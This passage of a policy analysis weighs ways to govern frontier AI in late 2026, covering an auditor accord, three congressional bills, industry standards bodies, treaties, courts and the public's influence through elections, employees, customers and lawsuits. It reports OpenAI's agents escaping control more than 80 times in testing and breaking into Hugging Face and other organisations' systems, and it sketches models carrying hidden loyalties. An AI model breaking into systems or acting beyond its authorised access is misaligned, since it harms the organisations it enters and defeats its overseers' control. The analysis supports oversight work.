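The accord covers training, where several of the 2026 incidents began, and on paper it demands more outside checking than California does. But it creates no legal duty, and Trump, who called it "morally binding", said AI companies should police themselves. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its commitments. Basu reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

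*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

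The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against, and the company will set those standards itself. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Accounting had the same problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent board.

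In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter asking government to go further and set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before companies use them internally and before release.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

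| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Testing, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
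| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the rules that people worried about builders want. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. The MONITOR Act would require a licence only at release, which would be too late to prevent an accident during testing but could still protect the public from a dangerous product. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. Under that rule, Hugging Face might not have had to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it.

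It is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The limit would apply to every American developer, so a careful company would not fall behind its American rivals by complying, though Chinese developers would still be free to continue.

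The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers, and would let states pass stronger laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but earlier federal drafts would have. One would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). States had passed America's only binding rules on frontier developers, so replacing them with a weaker federal law could have left the public less protected.

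The SAFE AI Act's largest weakness is delay. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. For comparison, 18 months before December 2026 was the summer of 2025, when the best models were the ones that barely helped beginners in the laboratory trial described earlier.

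A regulator also needs enough skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, says that a pre-release check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. That supports the SAFE AI Act's design. But government testers would need to understand systems that the companies struggle to monitor, and the companies can pay far higher salaries.

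### Companies that write their own rules

The leading developers are also planning their own standards body. Görgen, citing press reports, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include deciding how companies should report incidents. Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff that the developers would have to create it without the government.

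Companies know their own systems best, and they have good reason to want common standards, because a shared rule about testing would reduce the pressure on each to cut corners. One objection is that they would write rules they can easily meet. Görgen points out that when OpenAI published its reporting protocol, it left the Medicare incident off the accompanying list, although it had already told the Australian agency about it.

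An industry body can work if a regulator backs it. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and compares their performance, and operators take it seriously partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. No American agency yet has similar routine authority over frontier developers, so the AI companies' body would have to rely on its members' goodwill.

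Companies also influence the laws that would replace self-regulation. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim favours strong regulation, and Anthropic would probably describe the bill differently. But if the company that talks most about catastrophic risk proposes weaker rules than legislators do, other companies are unlikely to ask for stricter ones.

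### Rules aimed at outsiders

Most of these measures would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model. A government has to act either before release, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights, or afterward, through the websites that host models and the businesses that use them. For example, hosts can take down versions with the safeguards removed.

In November, two Republican House committee chairs proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They call American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models a security risk that would take years to undo.

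The proposal could protect a power company from a hidden flaw in a foreign model. It would not stop a ransomware gang, because it applies only to those seeking federal contracts. It could also make contractors more dependent on a few American suppliers unless good American open models become available in time.

DNA screening would help more against the worst kind of misuse. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous germ and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The biosecurity forecasters mentioned earlier thought compulsory screening and well-guarded closed models together would remove most of the extra danger from AI. But a 2024 American framework applied only to buyers who used federal research money, so others could still choose a company that did not screen. Compulsory screening would work whatever model the buyer had used and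 would not require anyone to restrict AI.

### Agreements between countries

National rules cannot bind a developer in another country, and the international agreements so far are weak. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

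The shared alerts could still be useful. Australia learned about the Medicare incident from an email sent to a public tip address. A named contact in each country would cost almost nothing and could have saved some time.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global AI framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could matter a lot if the United States and China joined it, since their developers build nearly all of the most capable models. But a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, and no international body yet has the right to inspect either country's data centres.

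### When the regulator is also a customer

Every binding proposal gives the government more power over AI companies, and that government also wants to use their models. The commerce secretary, who could block a release under the SAFE AI Act, serves the same president as the defence secretary who tried to punish Anthropic. If the commerce secretary blocked a model on classified evidence, outsiders could not easily tell whether the model was dangerous or the company had refused a demand. Evaluators inside the companies would also learn about new abilities before almost anyone else, and officials might want to use those abilities themselves.

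A law can make this kind of abuse harder by requiring the regulator to give written reasons, letting a judge with security clearance review the evidence, and ending an emergency order after 30 days unless the judge extends it. It could also bar the regulator's staff from passing what they learn to agencies that want to buy the model. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", but their outline is too short to show how strong those protections will be.

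Limits on the government's own use are rarer. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a new weapon must pass safety reviews and independent testing before it reaches American forces, but that no equivalent rules exist for AI. It adds that legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. It proposes public hazard levels for AI and permanent examiners inside the companies, like the staff the Pentagon already stations in contractors' factories. These examiners could tell whether a model was safe, but they could not stop an agency from using it to spy on the country's own citizens.

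#### Courts

Judges can overrule a president, and the California case forced officials to explain themselves. Judges can also act quickly. The California court temporarily blocked the measures about four weeks after Trump's order, but its final ruling took another five months, and the appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in both April and September. Courts can also act only when somebody brings a case. Anthropic sued because it had refused a demand and suffered for it. A company that quietly agrees has no reason to sue, and the people affected may never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to American surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove, without access to secret evidence, that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

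#### Legislatures

Congress can act without waiting for a case. It controls military spending, and some of its members can see classified programmes. It also passes a defence law every year. The 2026 law included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Congress could write Anthropic's two disputed limits into law, banning mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon said in February that it didn't want to do either, so a ban should barely constrain it. The quarrel was mainly about who decides, and a law would give that decision to an elected legislature. Neither a supplier nor a defence secretary could then change the limits alone.

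However, a legislature whose majority is loyal to the president may choose not to look. In the executive takeover described earlier, the legislature would also be one of the first institutions a plotter tried to weaken.

#### Several suppliers

Buying AI from several companies protects a government against any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its model. If an army relies on one supplier, there is a 5% chance that its whole AI force is disloyal. If it divides the work equally among three, the chance that all three are disloyal is about 0.01%. The chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%, but if only one is, the other two-thirds of the force could resist it.

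Having several suppliers gives much less protection against the government itself. If each supplier independently refused 80% of abusive requests, a government with one supplier would succeed 20% of the time. A government that could ask three in turn would succeed 49% of the time, because it needs only one to agree. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in this way. A legal limit that applied to every supplier would solve the problem, since the government would gain nothing by switching.

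#### Models that obey the law

Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), and warn that AI agents loyal only to their users could become "henchmen". The aim is to restore the protection that human officials and soldiers provide when they refuse to take part in a crime.

Deciding what is lawful can be hard, but military law has a partial solution. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but they don't have to settle difficult legal questions in the middle of a battle. A model could similarly refuse to falsify an election count or hide evidence from a court, and pass doubtful cases to a human. If a president and a court disagreed, it could follow the court's latest binding order.

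Someone outside the government's chain of command would have to check that a model behaved this way. Anthropic could not see how the military used its special versions of Claude. An inspector general or a congressional office could test such versions before agencies used them and again after every update.

A model that obeys the law also gives little protection where the law is weak. Compiling the detailed files on citizens that Anthropic warned about may already be legal in the United States. In a country whose ruler can rewrite the law, a law-abiding model would help him do anything he made legal.

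## What influence can the public have?

The public has much more influence over a few companies and governments than over thousands of anonymous people who misuse AI. People can sue a developer, vote out a president, cancel a subscription or back employees who speak up. None of that works on an anonymous person running a downloaded model at home. If such people are the main danger, the public has to work indirectly, by demanding better defences and limits on what developers release.

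Indirect pressure sometimes succeeds. Teenage victims of fake nude images campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The government can fine a website's owner even if the police never find the person who made the image.

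### Whom people trust

Polls suggest that Americans distrust both AI companies and the government that is supposed to regulate them.

| Pollster and date | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or none |
| The same poll | The same people | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or none |
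| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% said yes |
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | About 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Do you trust the EU, the US and China to regulate AI effectively? | In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China |

The table paraphrases the questions. The three-point gap between government and companies means little, because Pew asked about a different job for each. People may also distrust a government either because they think it is too weak to control the companies or because they fear what it would do with more power. Only the second group sees governments as a source of danger.

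All these polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. They also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

### Elections and political money

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 and that many of them stress the need to regulate AI. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, so the result doesn't show that the public wants AI regulated. But the new majority will run the committees from January 2027 and can summon executives and demand documents without the president's consent. Passing a law is harder, because Trump can veto a bill and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

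AI companies and their investors are trying to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. People who vote for a candidate who favors stricter rules may therefore be choosing someone supported with Anthropic's money and opposed with money from OpenAI's president.

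Wealthy companies don't always win political fights over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had wanted one. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had campaigned against the ban. The dispute continued that December, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

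### Protests and petitions

Petitions have shown that many people are worried, but they have not stopped any company. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

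Small protests have had even less visible effect. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop its race towards more powerful AI. Anthropic did not stop, and although it delayed a training run 14 months later, no public evidence links that decision to protesters.

Residents who oppose data centres have had more success, because a town council can stop a project by refusing a building permit, which a petition can't do even with 100,000 signatures. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though only $18 billion of that was blocked outright. Most residents object to noise, water use and electricity bills rather than to the risk of AI agents escaping human control, and a developer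 can often build somewhere else.

### Employees

Staff have more influence than outsiders because a company can't easily replace them and they know what happens inside it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. This shows how much power employees can have, though in this case they used it to reverse the board's decision.

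In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. But the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Maven grew into the system that Palantir now runs. In February 2025 Google also dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

Employees can also give evidence to people with more power. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former staff who see a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general urged OpenAI to make sure nobody suffers for reporting harmful conduct. They also asked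 it to stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show the testing was safe.

Employees' influence may fade sooner than any other. If AI takes over most of the research as well as the programming, a threat by 700 employees to resign will frighten management much less.

### Customers and shareholders

Customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal to replace Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems. On 28 February 2026, the day after the announcement, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to the data company Sensor Tower. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. OpenAI amended the agreement within days, though criticism from its own staff and others may also have contributed to that decision.

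A boycott in which subscribers switch from one frontier developer to another can change how companies behave, but it won't slow the field, because the money still goes to a frontier developer. Ordinary subscribers also have little influence over a company that earns much of its revenue from businesses.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November gave the public another possible way to influence the company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the first day's trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. On those figures, the new buyers own only about 5% of the company. They also cannot put a proposal to a shareholder vote before November 2027. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020 require an investor to hold at least $25,000 of shares for a year first, and smaller investors must wait longer.

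Shareholders may not be able to replace the board either. In 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and arranged for it to choose a majority of the directors. As long as the trust keeps that power, it protects Anthropic both from investors who want faster growth and from those who want more caution. The first group is probably larger, since people who buy shares usually want the price to go up.

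The public has already learned something from Anthropic's listing, because American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe their main risks. Anthropic's filing warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the insurance industry could cover. Two days later, opponents quoted that warning in a lawsuit against the company.

### Four lawsuits

Four court cases from the autumn of 2026 are the most relevant to the risks from companies and governments building frontier models. All were at an early stage when last reported, with no known ruling on their main claims.

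| Who is suing | Filed | Legal basis | Alleged wrong | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI subscribers | 18 September, federal court in California | Antitrust law | Four developers agreed to slow down | Judge has not yet approved the proposed nationwide class |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | 29 September, state court in San Francisco | California's computer crime law | OpenAI broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" |
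| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | 12 November, the same state court | California's Unfair Competition Law | Five developers endanger the public | No defendant had replied in court by 13 November |
| The state of California | 16 November, the same state court | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled the public | OpenAI says the state is singling it out |

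#### A case against slowing down

ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing for themselves and other subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes a subscription worth less. The case concerns the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably.

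The subscribers will have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Four executives' public praise for the same idea could reflect an agreement or just a shared opinion. Anthropic's later six-week delay doesn't help the subscribers much, since Anthropic acted alone.

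Such claims can fail early. In another case, a federal judge in California threw out the antitrust claim in a suit by ChatGPT users against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That dispute was about cloud computing, so it doesn't predict the result here. Ordinary complaints about advertising may be easier to pursue. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a judge let customers continue with part of a case about how much use of Claude their subscriptions included.

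Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private deals between powerful companies are a poor way to control AI. That is a reasonable worry about the companies building AI, but the case could also scare them away from cooperating on safety, as Felstead feared, even if the subscribers eventually lose. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

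#### A case for stopping

Public Citizen and the other nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new frontier models. Another group of plaintiffs objects that developers agreed to slow down. Both groups could win in principle, because a company can obey a court order to stop without making a deal with its rivals.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the executives' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's fear of "civilization destruction". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include building self-improving AI and developing superintelligence.

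The nonprofits face at least two legal obstacles. First, they need to show that they have lost money or property. They claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. Second, they need to show that the companies are doing something unlawful, and no American law bans building superintelligence. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. The 2026 break-ins support the claim about computers, but a judge could respond to them by ordering better security rather than a halt.

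Using executives' warnings against them may also leave the public knowing less about what the people building AI believe, because a company's lawyers could advise its leaders to stop talking about catastrophic risk.

A halt would bind only the five companies. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a halt of much more than three months would probably put them ahead. But they might slow down, because some of them train their models on answers from American ones.

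#### The Hugging Face cases

LASST's case tests whether a developer is responsible when its agents break the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but the computer crime law covers people who act "knowingly", so LASST also has to show what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST accuses the company of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June may help LASST show this.

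LASST was also not the victim of the break-in, but it mainly wants the court to prevent more hacking by OpenAI's agents rather than award compensation, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

The state's case is stronger in this respect because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue on the public's behalf without having suffered a loss himself. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites the BBC as reporting that this appears to be the first case brought by an American state over the incident. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away some of its gains and impose fines of $2,500 per violation.

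The size of the fines depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At $2,500 each, 80 incidents would cost $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled about its safeguards, the fine for a million customers would be $2.5 billion.

The public has already learned more from the investigation than it had from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents got into their systems. According to the state, some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The case could also settle how OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have heard about it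 from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published timeline includes an alarm from its own monitoring.

The Florida Attorney General is also suing OpenAI, under the state's consumer protection law, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. If that succeeded, it could influence chief executives more than a fine their companies can easily pay.

### Who has the least influence

All these efforts depend on people finding out what is happening. Bonta demanded documents from OpenAI in September, and by his account received mostly public statements, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state attorney general gets so little, a customer or shareholder will get less. Governments can hide even more, because no employee can legally describe a classified use of AI to a newspaper.

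Americans have little say over Chinese developers. They can't vote in China, and US courts can't easily enforce orders against companies there. Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out either, though the 2022 protests against COVID lockdowns suggest that public anger can sometimes change policy.

Most people live in countries with no frontier developer. Australians can't vote for the Congress that regulates OpenAI, even when an American AI agent has entered their health service. But any country can set conditions for selling AI to its citizens. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Sales conditions work best for products sold in a large market. They do little about an unreleased model whose agents enter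 a country's systems without permission, and a small country that bans a useful product may hurt its own citizens more than the company.

People everywhere would also lose bargaining power if AI gradually replaced workers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. They might still be able to vote and sue, but they would have less leverage over a government that ignored an election or a court order.
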